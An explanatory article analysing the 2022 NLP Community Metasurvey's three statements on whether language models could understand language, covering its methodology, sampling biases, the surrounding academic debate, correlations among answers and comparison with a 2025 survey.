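# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey on whether language models can understand language

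## Who was surveyed and how

In a 2022 survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers, 51% of those who took a side agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Respondents guessed, on average, that 49% of their colleagues would agree.

Both figures come from the NLP Community Metasurvey (the Metasurvey), which Julian Michael and ten co-authors, mostly at New York University, ran from May to June 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) presented the results at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. The questionnaire asked researchers about 32 contested statements, three of them on whether models can understand language and how anyone could measure it.

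Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds and studies computer systems that work with human language, including machine translation, speech recognition and language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the string "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". The model can also write text by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

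The prominent language models in mid-2022 were OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and Google's PaLM, introduced that April. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and PaLM had 540 billion. Both did well on standard tests of language understanding, and PaLM often equalled or surpassed human scores, as Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) noted in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. Specialists disagreed about what such scores meant. The Metasurvey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*), so its answers record what researchers thought before chatbots became a mass product.

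### Why the authors ran it

The project was modeled on two surveys of philosophers. In the PhilPapers Survey of late 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked the faculty of 99 leading philosophy departments for their views on 30 central questions, such as whether the mind is physical and whether free will exists. Alongside it, they ran the PhilPapers Metasurvey, in which philosophers predicted the survey's results.

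*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) explains why the predictions matter. In any discipline, some views are treated as received wisdom. Writers may use them as premises without defending them, and anyone who rejects them is expected to give an argument. Bourget and Chalmers think this status more likely depends on what most people in the field think most of their colleagues believe than on what most of them believe themselves. If most philosophers were dualists about the mind but thought most of their colleagues were physicalists, the dualists would still have to argue their case.

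They call a belief about what others in the field believe a sociological belief, and they give an example of the harm a false one can do. In their example, a philosopher accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction (roughly, between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is). Appealing to it would strengthen the article she is writing, but she leaves it out because she thinks a large majority of philosophers reject it. If a large majority actually accept it, she has needlessly made her article worse by her own standards. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that philosophers in the target departments predicted an even split on this distinction, while the actual division was 71 to 29 in its favour. On many of the 30 questions, the average prediction was off by 20 points or more.

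Michael and his co-authors suspected that NLP had the same problem. Researchers learn what others in their field think from invited talks, panels, conversations with colleagues and social media. None of these gives a fair picture of the field, because people seek out others like themselves and social media amplify voices that are already prominent or controversial. In his *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* (2022), Michael wrote that it was often unclear which positions researchers agreed on, which they still disputed and which they had abandoned. He and his co-authors wanted to learn both what researchers thought and "what people think people think".

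The fullest account of the harm done by misjudging other researchers' views is in the preprint by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as the later paper. An early-career researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Other researchers may devote pages, or whole research agendas, to defending a position they think is provocative when most of their readers already hold it. Others may build an argument on a premise they think is settled but much of their audience rejects. The argument then fails to persuade, and the preprint's authors fear that over time, groups with different starting assumptions will stop talking to each other. Researchers could easily make this last mistake about whether models understand language, since a paper can take either answer for granted.

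The authors called their results descriptive and said that a majority vote could not settle questions such as whether language models can understand language.

### How they built the questionnaire

The team looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about. They favoured issues on which people seemed to see themselves as a brave minority or a safe majority, and issues where knowing the field's opinions better might help researchers communicate. They brainstormed a long list, voted on it, and kept roughly the top 30. The selection reflects what these eleven people found contentious, and they acknowledge that it is subjective.

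In February and March 2022 Michael ran six pilot studies with about 26 participants from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Each group took the draft survey and then discussed it on a video call. He asked whether any questions seemed leading, why someone might refuse to answer, what might make them quit halfway, and whether the purpose was clear. Some groups worked mainly on AI ethics and others on machine learning, so that people with different perspectives would critique the wording. The team revised the statements and instructions after the pilots.

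Every item in the main part of the final survey was a one-sided statement of opinion. Such wording can push respondents toward an answer or build in an assumption, which the authors treat as a serious concern. A common remedy is to write a positive and a negative version of each statement and show each respondent one of them at random. The authors decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis. They also thought the direction of a statement was meaningful, since the people who would attack an opinion are not always the people who would defend its negation.

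Respondents could choose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, because the authors wanted people to work out which side they stood on. The instructions told respondents to pick a "weakly" answer even if they had only a slight preference, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of "weakly disagree".

Those who could not place themselves on either side had three ways out:

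- "Insufficiently informed on the issue", for people who did not know the subject well enough to form an opinion.
- "Question is ill-posed", for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing or found no coherent meaning in the statement.
- "Prefer not to say".

On every statement, fewer than 20% of respondents chose one of these options instead of agreeing or disagreeing, and on three quarters of the statements fewer than 10% did. The authors read this as a sign that the format worked. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that the totals for each side include many people who barely lean that way.

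The headline percentages are agreement rates, meaning the share of people who answered "agree" or "weakly agree" among those who took a side. This excludes anyone who chose one of the three opt-out answers. If 46 out of 100 people agree or weakly agree, 44 disagree or weakly disagree, and 10 opt out, the agreement rate is 46 out of 90, or 51%, although fewer than half of the 100 agreed.

At the end of each thematic section, respondents answered meta-questions, which asked them to predict the agreement rate for every statement they had just seen. They picked one of five ranges, each 20 percentage points wide, from 0–20% to 80–100%. They could skip a prediction, but the instructions encouraged a best guess. To compute an average, the authors counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so expectations of 41% and 59% both counted as 50%. The authors warn that this method may understate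 how widely respondents' expectations varied.

The NLP survey improved on the Bourget and Chalmers design it was modeled on by collecting opinions and predictions in one questionnaire of about 20 minutes. Bourget and Chalmers had collected predictions in a separate survey, which took more effort, and only about 23% of the people who took the first survey completed the second.

Predictions had to be about a definite group, so the NLP Community Metasurvey defined its target population as people who had co-authored at least two publications in the core ACL venues in the previous three years. Those venues are the society's main conferences and its two journals. The rule is objective, and it made it possible to compare respondents with the ACL's published statistics. The survey instructions give the size of the target population as about 5,650 people. The published paper gives a count of 6,323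 who met the requirement during the survey period.

### Who answered

The authors had no mailing list of the target population, so they advertised the survey on Twitter, where more than 100 people retweeted the first announcement, and on the ACL's membership mailing list. Four of them took flyers and "I took the NLP survey" stickers to the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. To reach senior researchers, they found email addresses by hand and sent personal invitations to 568 people who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. They also used Slack channels and the Chinese platform WeChat.

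As an incentive, the survey's organizers promised to donate $10 to a non-profit of the respondent's choice for each of the first 1,000 respondents. The largest share of the $4,570 donated went to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the rest went to a COVID-19 response fund, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly.

About 480 people completed the survey. Of these, 327 (68%) reported enough recent publications to belong to the target population, and the paper gives results only for them. Some readers have missed this restriction. Mitchell and Krakauer, for example, present the 51% as a share of all 480.

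The 327 respondents make up about 5% of the 6,323 people eligible. The philosophers got answers from 47% of their target group, after emailing all 1,972 members and sending reminders after one and two weeks. But 327 is large for a survey within NLP. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) recruited in a similar way across several disciplines and obtained 303 complete responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey on using paid online workers to collect data, had 155 respondents left for analysis after seven months of collection.

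The larger worry about the Metasurvey is that respondents selected themselves, after hearing about it through channels that reach some researchers more easily than others. The ACL's statistics give a rough idea of who is missing.

| Group | Metasurvey respondents | ACL |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Europe | 23% | 29% |
| Asia/Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
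| Women | 25% | 24% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

The ACL figures for region and students cover its members in summer 2021, and the figure for women covers attendees of its 2017 conference. Neither group is the same as the survey's target population. For instance, many student members may not yet have two recent papers, so the gap in the last row could be smaller in the target population.

The sample's plainest distortion is geographic, and Michael and colleagues call it one of the most concerning. They noticed during the survey period that few responses were coming from China. One of them shared the survey on WeChat, where several machine learning researchers based in China reposted it, and many of the personal invitations went to authors in Asia, but few responses followed. Michael and colleagues suspect that Twitter and their own networks account for much of the imbalance.

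Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 22% worked in industry. Faculty members and senior managers were the largest career group at 41%, and 39% of respondents had more than 20 NLP publications. The authors think academics and senior researchers are probably overrepresented, but they have no figures for the target population to compare against.

Twitter was the most common way respondents heard about the survey, at 37%. About three quarters used it to follow the field: 18% posted routinely and 58% read without posting much. Nobody knows the corresponding share among all active NLP authors, so any tilt toward Twitter users can't be measured. The authors partly defend the sample by noting that much of the field's public argument took place on Twitter, so a sample tilted toward its users still says something about the people taking part. This is a fair point, but it changes the population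 the results describe from active NLP authors to participants in that argument.

Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by reweighting it, counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and those from overrepresented groups less. If the authors had reweighted their sample to match the ACL's membership by region, each answer from Asia/Pacific would have counted just over three times and each answer from the United States about 0.6 times. They decided against any such correction for three reasons.

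First, they had no reliable demographic data on the target population. They could only have used stand-ins such as ACL membership, and any error in these would have biased the results in a new way. Second, some groups were too small. Eight percent of 327 is about 26 people, and tripling the weight of 26 answers mostly amplifies random variation. Third, the few researchers in Asia who responded had come across the survey and chosen to take it, and they probably differ from their colleagues at home in ways that no demographic question picks up. Giving them more weight could make the sample look balanced while making the results less accurate.

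The second and third reasons are strong for Asia but weaker for Europe, which supplied about 75 respondents and needed only a modest adjustment. For Europe, the case rests mostly on the lack of good population data. The NLP Community Metasurvey reports the raw shares, describes the known biases, and provides the results online in a form that lets readers compare the answers of different groups.

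## What the three statements on understanding claim

The fourth of the questionnaire's six thematic sections covered language understanding and contained three statements. One of them, the text-only statement, is that "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...". "Generative" here means that the model can produce text.

The multimodal statement makes the same claim about a multimodal model, which is trained on other data as well as text. The survey's examples are images and "sensor and actuator data", which would include a robot's sensor readings and the commands sent to its motors.

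The measurement statement claims that researchers can in principle "evaluate the degree to which a model understands natural language" by using text-only benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for comparing models. In the benchmarks the statement mentions, the model either sorts text into categories or writes text.

### The text-only statement, clause by clause

The word "some" means that the statement is true if just one text-only model could understand language, even if every other one understands nothing. That model doesn't have to exist yet.

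Fully disagreeing means holding that no text-only model, however large, could understand language in any non-trivial sense. Being unimpressed by every model of 2022 is not enough to justify that view.

The phrase "trained only on text" covers GPT-3 but excludes models that also learned from pictures or sensor data. Computer code counts as text.

The phrase "given enough data and computational resources" in the text-only statement sets no upper limit, so a respondent could consistently agree with the statement while believing that nobody will ever have enough text to build the model. By contrast, another statement in the survey, on whether scaling up existing techniques could solve any important problem in NLP, is limited to resources "that could come to exist this century".

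"Could" makes the statement a claim about what is possible. None of the survey's 32 statements was about whether any existing model understood language.

"In some non-trivial sense" makes the claim weaker still, since the model doesn't have to understand language as people do. The phrase presumably excludes senses so weak that a spelling checker would count as understanding language, but the survey included no standard for how much more a model would need.

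The table shows how people with three different views should answer if they take the wording literally.

| What the respondent believes | Text-only | Multimodal | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 understood nothing, but a far larger text-only model might understand | Agree | Agree | Could go either way |
| Only a model with some form of perception could understand | Disagree | Agree | Could go either way |
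| Paraphrasing a text correctly counts as understanding it | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The first respondent might choose only "weakly agree" on the text-only statement, because "might" is a hesitant word. But this person would then have little reason to reject the multimodal statement, since a multimodal model can learn from the same text and also from images. The second respondent shows that someone can accept the multimodal statement and still reject the text-only one.

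Neither view determines whether a respondent agrees with the measurement statement. The second respondent could think that a model needs to see the world to understand language, but that a written test would show whether it understands. The third has to agree with the measurement statement, because a written test can check paraphrases.

Today's leading models do not fit the text-only statement well. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out that developers no longer train the most capable language models on text alone. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. These judgments carry information about whether an answer communicated successfully, which raw text does not contain.

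A model that also learned from images clearly falls under the multimodal statement. A model that learned only from text and human ratings is harder to place, because ratings are quite unlike the images and sensor readings in the survey's examples. Even if one of today's leading models of either kind understands language, that would not show that the text-only statement is true, because the additional training on images or ratings might have made the difference.

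### The undefined word "understand"

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined in the survey, although the answers depend heavily on what the word means. They thought that any definition would risk assuming an answer to the question and that some respondents would certainly object to it. They told respondents to use their own preferred definition, meaning the one each respondent thought the research community should use. They did the same for "artificial general intelligence" in another section.

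Many respondents commented that the lack of a fixed definition of "understanding" made the section harder to answer and that they would have preferred to have one. Even so, only 3–5% of the 327 respondents, or roughly 10 to 16 people, called any one of the three statements ill-posed. This suggests that most respondents could work with the question, but they may have interpreted it differently, because someone with a clear definition of their own has no reason to call a statement ill-posed.

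One objection is that the even split could then be about what "understand" means. Suppose two researchers agree on everything a future text-only model will be able to do, including translating novels and answering questions about them. One calls this understanding, while the other thinks the word should be kept for beings that have experiences. They would give opposite answers without disagreeing about the model. This case is realistic, since debates about whether machines understand language often turn into debates about whether they are conscious, as Trott observes in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*

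Michael and his co-authors anticipated this objection and answered that how to use the word "understand" is an important part of the debate. This is a good answer for a survey meant to show which premises a writer can take for granted. Some readers will resist a paper that assumes language models can understand language because they doubt the models' abilities, and others will resist it because they object to the word.

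The reply is much less useful to anyone who wants to treat the result as expert opinion on what text-only models will be able to do. For that purpose, the survey would have needed either several statements, each with its own definition, or a follow-up question about which sense respondents had in mind. The authors suggest splitting another of their statements, on predicting people's psychological characteristics, because respondents read it in different ways.

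"What Do NLP Researchers Believe? Results of the NLP Community Metasurvey" warns that answers throughout the survey probably reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Respondents may recognise a statement as a familiar camp's slogan and answer according to whether they belong to that camp. The text-only statement seems especially open to this, because researchers had been arguing about it in public for four years.

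### Arguments the respondents could have known

The survey did not ask respondents why they agreed or disagreed, so we can't know how many of them any particular argument had persuaded. But the public debate was well known in the field. Michael, the survey's lead author, had taken part in it himself with *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), which discusses a paper that won an award at the 2020 ACL conference. He traces the debate to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread.

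The award-winning paper was by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning connects the form of language, such as the marks on a page, to something outside language. In particular, it connects form to what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives form and nothing else.
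3. Form alone contains no information about what it is connected to.
4. Therefore, the model has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment. A deep-sea octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. It can learn which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen life on land. Bender and Koller think it could not take over the role of one of the speakers, because it could not learn from the signals what they are about. They make the same point with computer code. A system that has read any number of programs but has never seen one run has no information about how to turn a program into its output.

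Anyone who accepts the whole argument should disagree with the text-only statement but can still agree with the multimodal one, because images and sensor data give a model some access to the world that people talk about.

Critics mostly attacked the third premise. Programmers often write tests into their code. For example, a program might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers usually expect their assertions to be true, a system that reads many of them could work out what setting a variable does without running a program. Michael and the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts raised this point in 2020, and Bender and Koller had considered it themselves.

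Ordinary language may contain similar evidence. People tend to say things that are true, so a sentence like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is a clue that two descriptions refer to the same animal. If text is full of such clues, a reader who has only text is less cut off from the world than the octopus seems to be.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested this reply mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a system that can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the correct answer. This is a generous version of learning from assertions. The system must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot ask questions, can use these representations to tell whether two expressions have the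 same value in any context where both can occur.

Their first theorem supports the critics. It covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The system goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the given expression, then uses that string's position as the expression's representation. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, so the system always succeeds.

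The second theorem is about languages in which the value of an expression can change with its context, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program has a different n but the same M. The system has to work out whether the check always comes out true.

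Suppose the system asks about n = 5, n = 40 and n = 1,000, and the check is true each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the check fails at n = 1,001. Asking about a larger n doesn't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number tried. No finite number of questions can rule this out, so the system cannot be sure of building a correct representation.

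This limits what a system can learn from assertions, but it does not refute the text-only statement. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect natural languages to be harder to understand than code. Their standard of success also allows no mistakes in any context, however large the numbers. If n has a known maximum, the system can learn all it needs about M with a small number of questions. People also make mistakes, and we still say that they understand language. A respondent could accept both theorems and still think that a model which gets nearly everything right understands language "in some non-trivial sense".

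Potts made a broader reply about the burden of proof. Potts, Icard and four colleagues (2021) wrote *Philosophy of understanding*, a section of a long report on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. They conclude that scepticism about future models "may be premature". They do not find it obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but they know of no definitive reason why the models could not. This fits the word "could" closely. But having no proof that something is impossible is weaker than having a reason to think it is possible, so a respondent persuaded only by this argument might well have chosen "weakly agree".

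Potts later became more confident. In Luohan Academy's article *Chris Potts*, he sees growing evidence that models learn to connect words with the concepts people use, which suggests to him that "they are on the road to true understanding".

The argument has continued since the survey closed. Cheng and Cotterell derived a limit on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. It rests on this equation:

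H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if they also knew the context, and the second is the amount that knowing the context would remove. A larger total lowers the maximum share of correct guesses, and no amount of additional text can raise that maximum.

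Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to have someone bring him one. Suppose that half of these shouts meant "bring me the slab" and the other half meant "watch out for the slab". Someone who had only the word could only guess, and would be right half the time.

The result supports Bender and Koller's emphasis on intention, but it applies equally to a human reader who has only the words. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model can often read that. The limit therefore matters most for facts about a situation that nobody writes down. It rules out complete understanding of what speakers intend, but the text-only statement requires much less than complete understanding.

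The measurement statement raises the separate problem that a model may do well on a test for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than random guessing.

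Someone who disagrees with the measurement statement can use this as evidence that high scores do not show understanding. But the revised test that exposed the failure was also text-only, which supports the claim that text-only tests can work in principle. Mitchell and Krakauer answer that the largest models can pick up patterns so subtle that every test may contain clues nobody has noticed. If they are right, a high score would be hard to interpret, though a low one could still reveal a lack of understanding.

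### How the claim gets shortened

Reports of the survey tend to omit some of these qualifications, starting with the survey paper itself. Its charts label the text-only statement "LMs understand language", where LM stands for language model. Respondents saw only the full statements, not these labels, as Michael and colleagues note in the preprint. The abstract of the published paper also describes respondents as split on "whether language models understand language", without "could" or any mention of text-only training. This summary would include a respondent who thought GPT-3 understood nothing, and agreed only that some future model could, among those who think language models understand language.

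In *Where AI researchers agree*, the news site The Decoder kept "could" but changed other parts of the statement. The question became whether "models like GPT-3", one existing kind of model, could understand language with enough data and computing power, whereas the statement allows for any text-only model that anyone might ever build. The article also describes the other 49% as people who "see no signs of this", which is about present evidence. A respondent could see no signs of understanding in any model of 2022 and still agree with the statement.

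The Decoder also gives the sample as 480, although the percentages it reports come from the 327 respondents in the target population.

Mitchell and Krakauer make the same mistake about the sample but are more careful with the wording. They quote the text-only statement in full and explain that it is about whether language models could "ever, in principle" understand language. But they present the result as evidence of a stark division in a debate they introduce as one about whether machines "can now be said to understand natural language". Their next paragraph is about people who think that current or near-future models understand. A quick reader could conclude that half of NLP researchers thought the models of 2022 already understood language.

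## How the answers split

Among respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that some model could come to understand language from text alone, and 67% agreed that one could if it also learned from images or sensor readings. 36% agreed that text-only benchmarks can measure how well a model understands language.

### What the totals contain

Each of these rates combines full and weak agreement, so a result of 51% could come from two convinced groups of about equal size or from respondents who barely lean one way or the other. New arguments would probably change few minds among convinced respondents, but one impressive model or good paper might change many among those who barely lean.

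Michael and colleagues give no figures for the balance of full and weak answers to the three statements, showing it only as coloured segments of a bar. Total agreement can be mostly weak, as it was for a statement on another topic for which they do give figures. Of those who took a side, 30% agreed that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% agreed fully.

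Two more figures, which the authors did not publish, can be calculated from the totals. If 51 in 100 people accepted the text-only statement and 36 in 100 accepted the measurement statement, at least 15 in 100 accepted the text-only statement and rejected the measurement one. Similarly, at least 16 in 100 accepted the multimodal statement but not the text-only one. Both figures are approximate because slightly different people opted out of each statement.

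The 15% are about three in ten of those who accepted the text-only statement. They thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that text-only benchmarks could not measure its understanding. Michael and colleagues likewise suggest that some things may be learnable from text alone without being measurable that way.

The 16 in 100 hold the position that Bender and Koller's argument leaves open, that a model needs some contact with the world outside language to understand it. The true number who accepted only the multimodal statement is probably close to 16, since few people should accept the text-only statement and reject the multimodal one. If so, of the 49 in 100 who rejected the text-only statement, about 16 accepted the multimodal one and about 33 rejected both. Most of the sceptics, then, had some objection beyond the lack of images and sensor readings. Some may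 have thought that understanding requires consciousness, and others that no system of this general kind could understand language, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

### Why better scores might not change minds

Low agreement with the measurement statement limits how far new benchmark results could settle the argument. Suppose a model's score on a written comprehension test rises from 70% to 99%. Someone who accepts the measurement statement has reason to conclude that the model now understands more, if the test is good. But someone who rejects it can attribute the gain to the model having learned more of the patterns in text, and keep the same opinion about understanding.

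This position is consistent because the statement includes the words "in principle". A person who rejects it believes that even a better test would not settle whether a model understands language. Other kinds of evidence could still persuade them, such as how a model interacts with objects and people in the physical world, or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

In another section of the survey, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance. Some respondents may have marked "weakly disagree" on the measurement statement because they were tired of benchmarks, without believing that text-only tests are useless in principle. A strong enough result could still impress them.

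### Who agreed

Men were more likely than women to agree with the text-only statement (58% against 37%). The difference between regions was larger, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. Men were also about twice as likely as women to agree with the measurement statement (43% against 21%).

Michael and colleagues found that the differences between groups were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. The rates for the smaller groups are still imprecise because the sample included 81 women and about 75 people in Europe. Random variation could easily shift either group's rate by 10 points, but it could not plausibly account for the whole 30-point gap between Europe and the United States.

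The reasons for these gaps are unclear. The authors compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so their comparisons do not show whether men and women in the same country and subfield would still differ. Women were much more likely than men (65% against 42%) to agree that solving some important problems in NLP will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as a sentence's grammar, and people who held that view tended to reject the text-only statement. The gender gap on understanding may therefore be part of a wider disagreement about what language technology needs, but this does not explain why men and women disagree about that.

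A respondent's demographic group is a poor guide to their answer. Almost four in ten respondents in the United States rejected the text-only statement, and about three in ten in Europe accepted it. Across the whole survey, answers varied more within demographic groups than between them.

### What agreement went with

Respondents' other opinions predicted their answers better than where they lived did. Michael and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. They ordered the possible answers to each statement from "disagree" to "agree", with the three opt-out answers in the middle. The correlation shows whether people who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with another. It is +1 if the two orders match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if agreement with one tends neither to rise nor fall with agreement with the other. Leaving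 out the opt-out answers gave nearly identical results.

The table lists opinions from other sections of the survey that correlated with agreement with the text-only statement. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

| Opinion | Correlation with the text-only statement |
|---|---|
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | +0.42 |
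| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | −0.38 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | −0.35 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will practically solve any important problem | +0.30 |
| NLP should give more priority to insights from fields such as cognitive science | −0.30 |

The published rates imply that about 37% of respondents outside the United States accepted the text-only statement, 24 points below the American rate. That gap corresponds to a correlation of only +0.22 between living in the United States and accepting the statement. A correlation of +0.42 is therefore substantial by the standards of this survey, though with many exceptions.

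The multimodal statement had similar but mostly slightly weaker correlations, including −0.30 with the view that the field focuses too much on scale. Opinions about scale were therefore correlated with opinions about whether models could understand language at all, both for models trained only on text and for those also trained on images.

Michael and colleagues see signs of two positions in this pattern. An "LM optimist" thinks that language models can understand language, that scaling up could solve most problems in NLP, and that it may lead to AGI. An "LM pessimist" thinks that the field puts too much effort into scale, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should look to linguistics and cognitive science for ideas. Michael and colleagues add that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals do not fit neatly into either position.

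The agreement rates support that caution, since most people who accepted the text-only statement were not optimists in the full sense. Only 17% of those who took a side thought that scaling up existing techniques would practically solve any important problem in NLP. So at least 34 in 100 must have accepted the text-only statement but rejected this claim about scale, which is two thirds of everyone who accepted the statement. Similarly, 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, so at least 23 in 100 held that view and also thought a text-only model could understand language.

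The NLP Community Metasurvey also looked for clusters of opinion with principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of answers along which respondents differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The analysis used 101 features of each respondent, covering both opinions and demographics. The leading component, labelled "Scaling Maximalism", runs from enthusiasm for large models to opposition to them. The text-only statement has the largest weight in this component, so it was the survey question most closely tied to the general argument about large models.

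The leading component explains only 11.7% of the variance in the data. The next explains 5.5%, and it takes 34 components to cover 80%. If the 101 features were unrelated and had equal variance, each component would explain about 1%, so 11.7% is a real pattern. But it is far too small for anyone to infer a researcher's other views from an answer about understanding, and the authors warn against using the clusters to reason about individuals.

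### How exact the 51% is

Two rough calculations, neither by the survey's authors, indicate how far the 51% could be from the rate in the whole target population.

One is the ordinary margin of error. For a random sample of 300 people, roughly the number who took a side, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 300) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points either way. If researchers drew many random samples of this size, about 95% of them would give a result within 6 points of the true rate. On this basis, anything from about 45% to 57% is compatible with the result, so the survey can't tell us which side had the majority. The results for the other two statements are clearer. Their margins are slightly smaller, and neither 67% nor 36% comes near 50%.

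This calculation wrongly assumes that every eligible researcher was equally likely to answer. The sample overrepresented researchers from the United States, where agreement was high. Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting their results, but the published rates are enough to do it approximately for this statement.

It first needs a rate for everyone outside the United States and Europe. Americans were 58% of the sample and agreed at 61%, which accounts for 35.4 of the 51 points. Europeans were 23% and agreed at 31%, which accounts for another 7.1. The remaining 8.5 points must have come from the other 19% of respondents, so about 44.7% of them agreed. ACL members were 35% American, 29% European and 36% from elsewhere, and with those shares the overall rate becomes

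0.35 × 61% + 0.29 × 31% + 0.36 × 44.7% ≈ 46%

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The ACL's members have the same regional mix as the target population.
- Similar shares of people opted out of the statement in each region.
- The respondents in each region think like their colleagues there.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because about 60 respondents, in countries from Canada to Japan, represent more than a third of the field. The overall figure would be 43% if the true rate outside the United States and Europe were 35%, and 50% if that rate were 55%.

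Reweighting would probably lower the 67% for the multimodal statement too, because living in the United States had the same +0.22 correlation with agreeing with it. Removing that majority would take a much larger drop, of about 17 points.

Neither calculation corrects for who chose to respond within each region, for the heavy recruitment through Twitter, or for respondents who meant different things by "understand". About half of the respondents accepted the text-only statement, and it is reasonable to think that opinion in the field was also closely divided, but the results are not enough to conclude that a narrow majority of NLP researchers accepted it.

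### Whether opinion has moved

Researchers may well answer differently now. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about how large language models had affected their field, and reported that the models' rapid growth took many people in the field by surprise. But 19 interviews cannot show how opinion as a whole has shifted. In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues suggested considering how views on scale and AGI might have changed, and mentioned an argument that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a step toward AGI.

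In his call for participation, Michael hoped the results would serve as a reference point for future surveys. But as of early December 2026, no published survey of NLP researchers appears to have repeated the 2022 statements on understanding.

Højer and colleagues ran the closest later poll between November 2024 and January 2025. Their 303 respondents came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics, cognitive science and other fields. They could agree or disagree, strongly or otherwise, that current systems based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, are intelligent, and 29% agreed. About 40% agreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent.

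The 51% and 29% figures are not directly comparable, partly because the question behind the 29% was about intelligence. When Højer and colleagues asked which criteria were relevant to intelligence, 86% of respondents chose generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations, 83% chose reasoning, and only 57% chose language understanding. For many of these researchers, a system could understand language without being intelligent, or be intelligent without understanding language.

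Another difference is that the 2022 statement was about what some model could do with unlimited data and computing power, while the 29% figure is about the systems of late 2024. A researcher could accept the 2022 statement and still think that no existing system is intelligent. The question about future systems is closer to the 2022 statement, but it was about whether they will be intelligent, which is a stronger claim than that one of them could be.

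The Metasurvey's results cover only recent authors in the main computational linguistics venues, while the later survey also included neuroscientists and psychologists. The mix of fields affects the total, because about 86% of those who named computational linguistics as their main area did not think current systems were intelligent, compared with about 55% in cognitive science.

Højer and colleagues do claim that opinion has changed, but in the opposite direction. When they asked which criteria current systems lack, only 36% of respondents selected understanding. They contrast this with the Metasurvey's even split and conclude that it "indicates a change since 2022".

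That conclusion is not well supported. Respondents were ticking items on a list, and someone who leaves a box empty may be unsure or may not want to commit. Højer and colleagues say that researchers seemed hesitant to state definitively what current systems cannot do. This effect can be large. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not select embodiment, defined in the questionnaire as being situated in a physical environment, as something current systems lack. The 64% who did not select understanding therefore can't all be assumed to think the systems understand. Even those who do think so may not have changed their minds since 2022, because ChatGPT learned from more than text.

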